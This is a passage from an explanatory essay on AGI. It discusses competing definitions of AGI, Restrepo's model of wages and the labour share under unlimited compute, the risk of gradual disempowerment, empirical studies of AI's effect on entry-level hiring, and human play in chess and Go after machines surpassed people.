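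The comparison works less well against the other critics. A hiker approaching the Alps gets closer to all of them at roughly the same rate, but a machine with a jagged profile can be much closer to AGI in some abilities than in others. GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and zero for storing memories. People who disagree about such a machine disagree about which abilities it needs, rather than where a border lies.

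Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could also accept that AGI refers to a real range of possible systems, even without a sharp boundary, and still think it is a bad goal. A rough definition may be enough to set a general direction for research, but some uses need more precision. A contract that pays out when AGI is reached needs to specify the threshold, which Microsoft and OpenAI never managed to do in public.

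### What could replace it?

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" in 2016 as AI that causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This concept is better than AGI for planning pensions, taxes or schools, because a government can prepare for a huge change without deciding whether the machines that cause it are intelligent. It also covers a collection of narrow systems that together transform the economy. But it is a bad basis for a safety rule, since nobody can be sure that AI is transformative until the transformation is well under way.

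Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do what a person working remotely can do, and can work alone for days or weeks. It runs as millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. This definition is more useful than AGI for thinking about one particular future because it includes speed and numbers, which may matter as much as intelligence. A single slow AGI would be a major scientific achievement, but it couldn't do a whole country's research, as millions of fast ones could.

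"Powerful AI" has some of the same problems as AGI, though. A machine might do mathematics at the level of a Nobel Prize winner and still be unable to manage a client, and Amodei's description doesn't settle whether that machine would count as powerful AI. Amodei also runs a company that is trying to build powerful AI, so Aguilera Briones's questions apply to his term too.

For safety decisions, a threshold for a specific dangerous capability is much better than either. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published such thresholds. A typical one is whether a model could substantially help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. A model could do this and still fail every test of AGI, so a company that waited for AGI before adding safeguards would add them too late. With a threshold, engineers also know what to test before they release a model. The main weakness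 of thresholds is that they cover only the dangers somebody thought of, and the companies mostly write their own.

Even a goal that sounds specific can be vague. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, want to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Decoder, but they plan to "define what that means" when the time comes. This goal is more useful than AGI only if they define it before they announce reaching it.

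In contracts, the best replacement for AGI is often something unrelated to intelligence. Microsoft and OpenAI eventually settled on dates and a limit on payments. Even in October 2025, when AGI was still in the agreement, they used compute limits to restrict the models Microsoft could build with OpenAI's technology before AGI. Both companies could measure compute, although it is a weak indicator of how clever a model is.

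None of these terms fully replaces AGI. Narrow systems could transform an economy or help to make a weapon, and Goldfeder and colleagues' Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, like powerful AI, requires much more than matching people. "AGI" is still the most convenient name for a machine that can do roughly everything people can. It is good enough for discussing where AI is going, but anyone who wants to pay, regulate or make predictions based on AGI should first say which tasks they mean and who will check that a machine can do them.

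## What would AGI do to the economic value of human thinking?

Economists who model AGI usually choose the widest set of tasks, which is everything people do for money. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives the most explicit account of what would then happen to wages. Pascual Restrepo studies automation at Yale and sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. He concludes that people could still earn money by working, but that nearly all income would eventually go to the owners of computers.

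### Restrepo's premises

Restrepo assumes that AGI exists, which for him means knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite, though possibly enormous, amount of compute. A machine that needed a whole data centre to replace one gardener would satisfy this premise, although nobody would use it. He includes physical work by counting the energy robots use along with their computing. He also includes work that seems to need a human touch, such as therapy. He imagines an AI therapist that is always available, never tires and knows its patient perfectly, and argues that enough compute can make up for whatever it lacks.

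His other premise is that compute keeps growing without limit. He cites the long record of improving chips and an estimate that the world's computers could eventually perform 10^54 operations a second, compared with about 10^21 now.

Restrepo then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. The economy needs ever more bottleneck work to keep growing, such as work in energy, food, logistics and science. If the supply of this work stopped growing, its price would rise without limit. Supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality, design and the work of judges, can stay at the same level while everything else expands, and its price stays within bounds. Some of these examples are debatable, since an economy with a thousand times as many contracts might well need more judges, but Restrepo offers them only as illustrations.

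He derives five propositions about the long run:

1. Machines take on all bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while some supplementary work may stay entirely human.
2. Output becomes the sum of what compute contributes and what people contribute.
3. Output grows at the same rate as compute.
4. A worker's wage settles at the value of the compute that the worker saves, or below it.
5. The labour share, which is the part of national income that goes to workers and not to owners of capital, falls towards zero.

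Machines have to take on the bottlenecks because if only people did one of these tasks, it would hold back everything else as compute grew. The task's price would rise until it was worth automating, however much compute that took.

### Why output becomes a sum

A hypothetical economy has 100 workers and two tasks, calculation and negotiation. It needs both, because calculations are worthless if nobody makes a deal. Each worker can do one unit of either task per day, and the economy's daily output in dollars is 200 × √(calculation × negotiation).

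Before AGI, machines can calculate but not negotiate, so workers do all the negotiating. With Q units of compute and L workers, output is 200 × √(Q × L). Each extra unit of compute makes workers more valuable, because each worker has more calculations to use. In a competitive market, half the income goes to workers.

After AGI, one unit of compute can do one unit of either task. Another worker who starts negotiating frees a unit of compute for other work, so the worker adds exactly as much as one more unit of compute would. Workers and compute form a single pool of Q + L units, which the economy divides equally between the two tasks. Output is 200 × (Q + L)/2, or 100 × (Q + L).

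| Units of compute | Before AGI: output | Wage | Labour share | After AGI: output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $20,000 | $100 | 50% | $20,000 | $100 | 50% |
| 900 | $60,000 | $300 | 50% | $100,000 | $100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | $199,000 | $995 | 50% | $1,000,000 | $100 | 1% |

Wages rise with compute until AGI arrives. After that, each worker earns $100 however many machines there are, because a worker produces as much as one unit of compute, which is always $100. The workers' total income stays at $10,000 while the economy grows.

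Restrepo proves this for any mix of tasks, as long as doubling all the inputs doubles the output. If all work is bottleneck work, the general formula is:

Y = A × (Q + Σ CEU(s) × H(s))

Y is output, A is the output from one unit of compute, and H(s) is the number of people with skill s. CEU(s) ("compute-equivalent units") is the amount of compute a machine needs to match one person with skill s. People who can do several tasks do the one that would take a machine the most compute, because that saves the most compute. Their wage is A × CEU(s).

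On this account, pay depends on how hard a task is for machines, not how hard it is for people. If a machine can check a contract with very little compute but needs a lot to repair a boiler, someone who can do both will earn a living by repairing boilers, and a lawyer who can't repair them will earn very little.

This limit also applies to supplementary work. Suppose a machine needs five units of compute to match a waiter, and the waiter earns the value of three. The restaurant keeps the waiter because the machine would cost more, but if waiters' pay rose above the value of five units, the restaurant would buy the machine. In Restrepo's model, such jobs stay human because plenty of people can do them and wages are low. *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) is therefore too definite a headline. Restrepo calls it an "intriguing possibility" that machines may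 never take over much of today's work.

### What comparative advantage can and can't do

A common reply to fears about automation is that even if machines are better at everything, they can't do everything at once, so people should specialise in the work where their disadvantage is smallest. The economist David Ricardo made the same argument about countries in 1817. Similarly, a lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him, because she can spend that time on legal work.

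The argument works as long as compute is scarce. Compute used to repair a boiler can't be used for something else, so it is worth paying a person to do the repair instead, which keeps wages above zero.

Specialising does not preserve people's share of a growing economy. Suppose a machine needs 20 units of compute to repair a boiler, and people specialise in repairs while machines do everything else. As compute grows, the supply of everything except working boilers grows too, so the price of a repair rises until it equals the value of 20 units of compute. Machines then start repairing boilers as well, and the price can't rise above that value, however large the economy becomes.

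Restrepo points out that Ricardo's principle does not require both sides to specialise. When a large country trades with a small one, the large country may produce both goods and set their relative price. AGI would be like a very large country that keeps growing.

### How far away is the limit?

In Restrepo's model, the labour share can't be higher than the human part of all computing power:

Maximum labour share = human compute / (machine compute + human compute)

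Restrepo estimates that a brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, though he uses 10^15 as the lower figure later in the paper. All the world's computers, at a combined 10^21 operations a second, would match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. The world has about 8 billion people, so even using 10^16, the maximum labour share would be over 99.99%. Lichtenberg's article makes the limit look much nearer because it gives 10^18, Restrepo's upper estimate for one brain, as the computing power of all human brains combined.

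The formula applies only once machines can do all bottleneck work, which they can't yet, and it leaves out land and buildings. It therefore doesn't describe today's US economy, in which workers receive about 60% of income.

Restrepo's estimate of world compute is also out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), AI chips equivalent to about 16 million Nvidia H100s were running at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates an H100 at about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, which gives a total of roughly 3 × 10^22 operations a second. That is about 30 times Restrepo's figure and equivalent to 30,000 to 3 million brains.

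The stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling every year, it would match all human brains between 2033 and 2037, and the maximum labour share would fall to 1% about four years later. This pace probably can't last, because spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, also note that chips are improving more slowly. Microprocessors got 52% faster each year between 1994 and 2003, but only 4% between 2015 and 2018. If compute grew by 50% a year instead of tripling, the 2033 date would move to about 2045.

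The brain may also be the wrong benchmark, because wages in the model depend on how much compute a *machine* needs for the job. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that the hardware on which OpenAI ran its models in 2025 could support about 100,000 AI workers if each needed as much compute as a brain. Its estimate based on how much text GPT-5 produced, and how much it needed for a task, is about 7 million, with a plausible range from 400,000 to 300 million. Both estimates apply only to tasks that GPT-5 could do.

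Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimated in October 2026 that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once, using leading models. The world has about 3.5 billion workers, so even if each agent could fully replace a person and worked around the clock, people would still do over 80% of the work. But the same hardware could run billions of agents based on efficient open models, and if those were good enough, machines would soon do most of the work. The timing therefore depends at least as much on how efficient a capable model turns out to be as on how many chips there are.

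A single occupation could reach its wage limit much sooner than the whole economy. Epoch AI also found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a machine that does a job for $100 an hour would do it for less than $8 an hour a year later, and someone with no other skill couldn't charge much more than that. But Epoch AI measured performance on tests of mathematics, science and games, and costs may fall more slowly in ordinary jobs. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of jobs that involve looking at things, such as inspecting products. It found that people would stay cheaper than machines for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

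### Would workers gain or lose?

Restrepo's sixth proposition is more optimistic. It holds that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before. Suppose some workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced things the old way. If they could produce more there than they earned outside, then in a competitive economy they would already be working that way. They must therefore earn at least as much in the AGI economy as they could produce in the zone.

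But "before" here means an economy with no compute at all. In the example above, 100 workers with no machines would put 50 people on each task and produce $10,000, or $100 each, the same amount they earn after AGI. The proposition would still be true if AGI arrived when the economy had 9,900 units of compute and their wage fell from $995 to $100.

Thompson and colleagues make this objection in general terms. They write that it is unclear whether workers would benefit from moving from today's partial automation to full automation, and they cite evidence that wages fall when machines take over the tasks that need the most expertise. The objection is serious because people will compare their pay with last year's pay, not with pay in a world without computers.

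How much automation disrupts wages depends on what limits it. If compute is scarce, machines take over each task gradually, and total wages rise throughout the transition. If compute is plentiful and companies are waiting for better algorithms, wages for a skill drop suddenly when machines can do the last task that needed it. Until then, people who can still do something machines can't may earn a large premium.

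### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models this transition by dividing all work into tiny tasks and ranking them by complexity, meaning how much compute a machine needs for each. As computing improves, machines can do more complex tasks. The outcome depends mostly on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity. If they do, machines can eventually do all of them, but otherwise some tasks always remain for people.

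| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining tasks each year, for ever | They rise almost as fast as output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
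| Bout of automation | Many tasks very soon, then a long tail of harder ones | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the last scenario, rapid automation lowers wages at first because too many workers compete for the remaining human tasks. Wages recover once investment has supplied enough machines for the automated tasks, because the human tasks then limit output again and their price rises. But *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), summarizing the model, explains that if automation is too fast, wages can fall even though machines never become able to do every task.

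Under Korinek and Suh's settings, full automation lowers the wage by 64%, from about 1.40 units of output to 0.50, while the economy grows by 18% a year. Workers in the model would also earn 0.50 if they had no capital at all. The fall is compatible with Restrepo's claim that workers gain, because wages end up in the same place in both models. Restrepo compares that wage with what workers would earn in a world without machines, while Korinek and Suh compare it with what they earn when machines already make them more productive.

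In at least one model, *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026), AI raises wages because it makes labour more valuable overall, even though it replaces people in some tasks. Wages fall only if AI can replace labour very easily, which Yango considers implausible given the usual estimates of how easily technology replaces labour. Those estimates come from technologies that could do only some of what people do. They are a reasonable guide to the next few years, but they don't cover a machine that can do every job.

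Wages can also rise in Restrepo's model if AI does scientific research as well. Better technology makes each unit of compute produce more, so a worker whose labour saves a unit of compute earns more too. In his equations, the growth rate of technology equals that of compute divided by β, which measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If compute grows by 20% a year and β is 2, wages grow by 10% a year and output by 30%. Workers become very rich by today's standards, although the labour share still falls to zero.

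### Could wages fall below subsistence?

A wage above zero may still be too low to live on. Suppose a worker earns $100 a day and can rent the land that grows a day's food for $5. If a company could earn $150 a day by covering that land with solar panels for a data centre, the landlord would want at least $150. The worker would still earn $100 a day, but that would no longer buy a day's food. Similarly, horses could pull as much in 1950 as in 1910, but by 1950 most farmers had found better uses for the land that grew the horses' feed.

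*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes this possibility for land, energy and raw materials. The economy could look wealthy while basic goods became unaffordable. Korinek and Suh found a milder version when they added to their model a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that received 10% of income. Even in the business-as-usual scenario, wages peaked after about 10 years because the shortage held back investment in the machines that make workers productive.

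Restrepo accepts that his argument about the zone without AGI fails if the zone has to compete with the rest of the economy for scarce resources. Thompson and colleagues raise the same problem, using rare earth minerals as their example. Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land, and that combined income from wages and land would rise in any case. That would be enough for someone who owns land, but a tenant with no savings would have to pay the higher rent out of wages alone.

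Starvation wages are therefore possible in these models but don't follow from AGI alone. They also require that machines compete for the things people need to survive, that supply can't keep up, and that people who own nothing get no help.

### Goods that need a person

Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute can replace every kind of work. Their example is sport, which people watch because the athletes are human and have to struggle. This can apply to thinking as well, as in chess, where Carlsen loses to the best programs but people still follow his games.

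If people always spent a fixed share of their income on goods that only people can provide, the labour share would never fall below it. If that share were 20%, workers would get 20% of income, and their wages would grow with the economy. In Restrepo's terms, providing these goods would be bottleneck work that no amount of compute could do, so his premise about AGI would be false.

It is unclear how much people would pay to have a human do the thinking. Thompson and colleagues note that as people get richer, they spend more of their money on healthcare, education and entertainment. Much of that work now involves human contact, but patients mainly want to get better. Restrepo asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a superior AI doctor because it lacked a human touch, and most surely wouldn't. Most paid thinking is similar, because clients want a good result, such as correct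 accounts. Chess is an exception, since fans want to watch a person think.

Society could also reserve some jobs for people by law or custom. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and mention priests and judges. With enough of them, wages could keep growing even after machines could do everything, though the economy would produce less than it might. The number of these jobs would be a political decision, so they would last only as long as people had the power to keep them.

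### Does physical work protect the labour share?

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, bases the argument on physical work instead. Moravec's paradox refers to the fact that walking is harder for machines than chess. Bara estimates that language models use 10^11 to 10^13 operations for reasoning tasks, while skilled robot movements need 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second. If machines can never do some essential physical task, workers keep a fixed share of income.

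The mathematics is right, but the result depends on the word "never". Bara mistakenly says that Restrepo assumes every task needs the same amount of compute. Restrepo lets the amounts differ without limit, provided each is finite. In Bara's example, a physical task takes ten million times as much compute as a mental one, and compute grows by about 22% a year. The labour share falls to 50% after 11.5 years, when machines can do the mental work, and reaches zero after about 92 years. If compute tripled every year, as it did in 2025, the labour share would reach zero after about 17 years.

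An infinite cost is hard to defend, because human bodies do these tasks with a modest amount of energy. It makes more sense for goods that people want only from other people. Either way, Bara's argument gives little reassurance to people who think for a living, because the remaining income in his example goes to manual workers.

### Who owns the compute?

If most income goes to compute, who owns the compute matters more than how much anyone earns in wages. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone has about a quarter, and all Chinese companies together have just over 5%. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that the five American companies' share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all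 the computing power they use.

Millions of people own shares in these companies, many of them through pension funds, so concentrated control doesn't mean that five people would receive all the income. But share ownership is also very unequal. Lichtenberg quotes Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, as saying that 40% of Americans have no meaningful stake in capital markets.

The wealth gap could widen by itself. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, argues that capital and labour have so far depended on each other. When the rich invested more, the extra machines made workers relatively scarce and raised their wages, which limited inequality. If machines can replace workers, more investment no longer has this effect. If two people own the same amount of compute, earning 10% a year, and one reinvests all the income while the other spends half, the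 first will have about ten times as much as the second after 50 years. Someone who started with only a constant wage would be far behind both.

According to a reply called *Dos Capital*, this forecast assumes that people will remain the main owners of capital, that governments won't redistribute much of it, and that everyone will respect property rights indefinitely, however large the fortunes become. Few property rights have survived that kind of strain for centuries, so the forecast is best read as what would happen if nobody intervened.

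A small tax on the owners of the machines could make up for workers' lost income. In the example with 9,900 units of compute, the owners receive $990,000 a day. A tax of just over 1% would double every worker's income, and one of about 9% would make up for the whole fall from $995 to $100. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) expect governments to need such taxes in any case. Taxes on wages would stop raising much money, and taxes on consumption might too as AI systems absorbed more of what the economy produced. That would leave taxes on capital. But workers would be asking for this money at a time when the economy could do without their labor.

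### Bargaining power

Before AGI, production in the example would stop if all the workers went on strike. After AGI, with 9,900 units of compute, the same strike would reduce output by 1%. Restrepo's title refers to this difference. He writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the AGI world "we would not be missed".

In their 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments and companies that earned their money from AI would have less reason to educate people, keep them healthy or listen to them. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of some oil-rich governments to neglect their citizens because their revenue comes from oil rather than taxes. Laine had already argued in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* that AI able to replace human labour would give the powerful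 less incentive to care about people.

Kulveit and colleagues apply the argument to culture and the state as well as the economy. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also by being necessary to them. A state that let its workers starve, for example, would soon have no economy or army. AI would weaken both kinds of influence. Companies that kept people in charge would lose to faster competitors, and the winners could use their profits to lobby for rules that suited them. People could lose influence this way without any AI system rebelling. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become irreversible, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

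History supports part of this. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) sets out the case that democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution partly because employers needed skilled workers, and because workers who could read and lived in cities were better at organising strikes. But Trammell and Ho also think the argument may be too fatalistic. Almost every developed country makes large payments to people whose work it doesn't need, including the elderly and the disabled. The rich pay for this partly because they all support a legal system that punishes anyone who cheats on their taxes.

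Pensions are only moderately good evidence for this reply. Retired people can vote, most of them used to work, and nearly everyone who pays for pensions expects to receive one. A permanently unnecessary population would be able to vote but would lack the other two advantages. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* is similarly cautious. It says that established democracies will probably last for at least a while, and suggests that even a tiny amount of redistribution might let the poor live very well in a sufficiently rich world.

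*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions another assumption, that AI progress would continue without interruption while people gradually lost their influence. This is a fair challenge to Kulveit and colleagues, because millions of people who lost their income would still have votes for some time and might use them to slow AI down. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that pressure in one area spreads to the others, so the companies that gained from AI could influence voters too. Which effect would be stronger probably depends on how quickly people lost their influence, since they can resist only while they still have some.

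The form of redistribution matters for the same reason. Trammell and Ho compare proposals by how much control they give citizens. A universal basic income gives people money but leaves the machines with their owners, so a later government could stop the payments. A state investment fund would own part of the machines on the public's behalf. Giving each citizen shares would go further, since people could vote at company meetings and receive dividends directly rather than through the state. At the extreme, they imagine giving citizens switches to shut down their part of the equipment, which would restore something like the power to strike. They admit that this sounds cartoonish and would carry immense risks, but without some such power, even shareholders rely on courts to enforce their claims.

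## What has happened to human work and skill so far?

In late 2026, employers still need nearly all their workers, unlike in the economy Restrepo describes, which would lose little if people stopped working. The clearest change so far is that some employers are hiring fewer beginners, especially in programming. Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

### How many people use AI at work?

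A quarter of US business establishments use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Among computing and publishing firms the share is above 60%. The bureau asks whether a business uses AI "in any business function", a broader question than the one it asked before November 2025, so comparing the new figure with older ones could exaggerate the growth.

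European figures look much higher. Lebastard and Sondermann (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, analysed a European Central Bank survey of about 5,000 firms, two-thirds of which said that their employees use AI. Europe probably isn't far ahead, though. An assistant who tidies up emails with a free chatbot is an employee using AI, but her manager may not count that as use by the business. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that, in the same survey, only 7% of firms used AI intensively in late 2025.

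Surveys of employees show the same gap between trying AI and relying on it. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees told Gallup that they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day (*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, November 2026). In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had some effect on their operating profit, the same share as before. The effect could be tiny, and the companies estimated it themselves.

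### Fewer jobs for beginners

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied employment using records from ADP, which runs the payroll for firms that employ over 26 million people in the United States. They followed one set of these firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models, then compared how employment in each group had changed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

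Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore at 89% of its old level, which is 19% below the 110% it would have reached if it had also grown by 10%. This gap is the study's headline figure, and it does not mean that AI has destroyed 19% of young workers' jobs. The gap was 15% a year earlier. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

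Firms made the change almost entirely by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base salaries barely moved. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Anthropic's Claude, and was flat or rising where they mostly use it as a helper. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the figures monthly, shows large declines for young software developers and customer service staff, but job gains for young home health aides, whose work is mostly physical and personal.

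Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways besides AI, so the researchers checked whether something else could explain the gap. The table compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth.

| What the comparison allows for | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
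| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points, possibly zero |

Allowing for education halves the gap, and there are two possible explanations. Something other than AI, such as disrupted teaching in the pandemic, may have hurt graduates' prospects. Or AI may be hurting graduates in particular, because it is good at the written, standardised knowledge that colleges teach. In the second case, allowing for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

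About 13 of the 30 points that exposed occupations have lost against the others since mid-2020 only reversed their pandemic boom. The sample may be a bigger problem, since it contains few small firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in a large government survey, and the 2-point gap could have been chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as early warning signs and do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause.

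### Did AI cause it?

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't is unreliable, because early adopters tend to differ from other firms already. Raymond and Dillon (2026) avoided this problem in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*. They studied 5,414 multinational firms' use of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code and answers questions about it. Microsoft owns GitHub and employs Dillon in its research division. All the firms already stored their code on GitHub, and each reviewed its GitHub contract on a schedule set before Copilot existed. A review is the easiest time to buy an extra product, so firms with early reviews tended to get Copilot early, for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

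A year after its review, a firm was 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than a firm still waiting to be reviewed, and it was hiring 7.6% fewer technical workers. For most firms the review made no difference to whether they had Copilot, so the effect must have been larger at the firms that got it because of the review. Raymond and Dillon estimate that those firms made about 39 technical hires a quarter instead of 55, a reduction of 29%. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%. Hiring of experienced ones held steady, though firms now wanted more years of experience and more advanced degrees. There was no measurable effect on job losses. Hiring of accountants did not change either. It probably would have fallen if the reviews had simply coincided with budget cuts.

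This is the best evidence so far that AI has reduced the demand for beginners, at least in programming. Apparently a firm whose senior engineers can get simple code from a machine has less reason to pay a junior to write it, even though beginners usually gain the most from AI's help in experiments. But the reduction in hiring was less than 0.2% of the average firm's workforce per quarter, and the people these firms didn't hire may have found work elsewhere. Raymond and Dillon also attribute at least half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022 to general conditions in those occupations. Their data end in June 2025, so they don't cover the much more capable agents that came later.

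Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found no such effect in Denmark. They asked 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Up to December 2024, pay and hours had changed no differently for chatbot users than for comparable non-users, and the results rule out an average effect of more than 2%. Young Danes in exposed occupations were losing ground too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at other workplaces.

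Timing probably explains part of the difference, since chatbots were only two years old when the Danish records ended. The two studies still conflict, because software developers were among the 11 occupations and showed no effect. The Danish workplaces chose whether to encourage chatbots. If those that did were already growing faster, as Raymond and Dillon found for firms that adopted Copilot, that growth might have hidden a slowdown.

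Tasks did change in Denmark. Among chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other work. About 17% of users at workplaces that promoted chatbots had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output for errors, compared with 8% elsewhere. However, people's estimates of the time they save may be unreliable. In early 2025, METR timed 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks and found that AI tools made them 19% slower, although they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have become far better since then, but people may still misjudge how much time they save.

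The European Central Bank's survey has the most positive results. Overall, firms that used AI hired and dismissed people at about the same rate as those that didn't, and heavy users were about 4% more likely to be adding staff. Hiring was weaker only among the 15% of AI users that used it to cut labour costs. Lebastard and Sondermann allowed for each firm's size, sales, profits and prospects, but the survey still can't show that AI led to the hiring, because an expanding firm has more reason both to hire and to try new technology.

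### Graduates and the whole economy

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. But *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with earlier summers or with older graduates.

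Both could be right. A computing graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed but earns less than she would have as a programmer. Losses in a few subjects can also disappear in an average over all graduates.

Effects on the whole economy are even harder to find. Yale's Budget Lab found that the mix of occupations stayed mostly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. The Budget Lab's October 2026 analysis again found no clear sign of an effect on employment, EconoTimes reports in *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Even in the ADP records, employment grew by 6% overall and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations between November 2022 and June 2026.

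Layoff counts are a poor substitute for these studies. Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 US layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies blamed on AI. This count leaves out jobs that companies decided not to fill, and it may include cuts they would have made anyway. By another count, which Lichtenberg also cites, such layoffs fell from a record 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October, a 97% drop that does not reflect an equal drop in AI's usefulness.

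Forecasts go far beyond these measurements. Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The Copilot study makes the prediction about entry-level jobs easier to believe. But if the gap for young workers kept widening by four points a year, it would be about 35% in mid-2030, and that would not mean 35% of their jobs had been lost. The gap could also widen much faster, and nobody has measured how the agents of late 2026 will affect hiring.

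### Where AI does most of the work

Anthropic is probably the furthest along in handing work to AI. According to Infobae, the company reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September. Its engineers increasingly tell Claude what to build and then review the result, instead of writing the code line by line.

The 90% is a share of code, which is a poor measure of work. Anthropic also reported that each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. At that rate, an engineer's entire 2024 output would be only 2% or 3% of today's, so engineers could be writing as much by hand as they did in 2024 while Claude wrote more than 90% of the total. They almost certainly write less, but we can't infer that from the percentage. We also can't infer who did the thinking, since a two-line correction can take a day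 to find.

Another of Anthropic's figures gets closer to that. In a September post, the company estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It based the estimate on ratings by its own models. Models can rate work too highly, as the Center for AI Safety's automated grader of freelance projects did. The increase is probably too large to be only a grading error, but the true share could be much lower or higher than 26%.

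These figures are a poor forecast for other offices because Anthropic's staff have advantages that a hospital or a law firm lacks. They build the tool they use, know its weaknesses and work mostly on code, which they can test automatically.

### Chess and Go after the machines won

Professional Go players got better after 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a strong program to grade more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. The quality of their decisions had hardly changed for decades, then rose after AlphaGo. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these were better than the new moves of earlier years.

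A program did the grading, so the result partly reflects people playing more like programs. But a program that beats everyone is a good judge of Go, so most of the improvement is presumably real. The improvement didn't console Lee, who retired in 2019 and said that AI was an opponent nobody could defeat.

In 2023, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, without any help from a computer during play. He used a weakness found by another program, which researchers had trained to look for flaws in KataGo. It found that KataGo could overlook a threat to a large ring of its own stones.

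Chess offers a longer record of people and machines playing on the same side. Kasparov tried it first, in a 1998 match against Veselin Topalov in which both players could consult a computer. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier without computers, but with them the match ended 3–3. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), he explains that the computers took over calculating tactics, which had been his main advantage. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov thought they won because they were better at steering their computers and deciding which one to trust.

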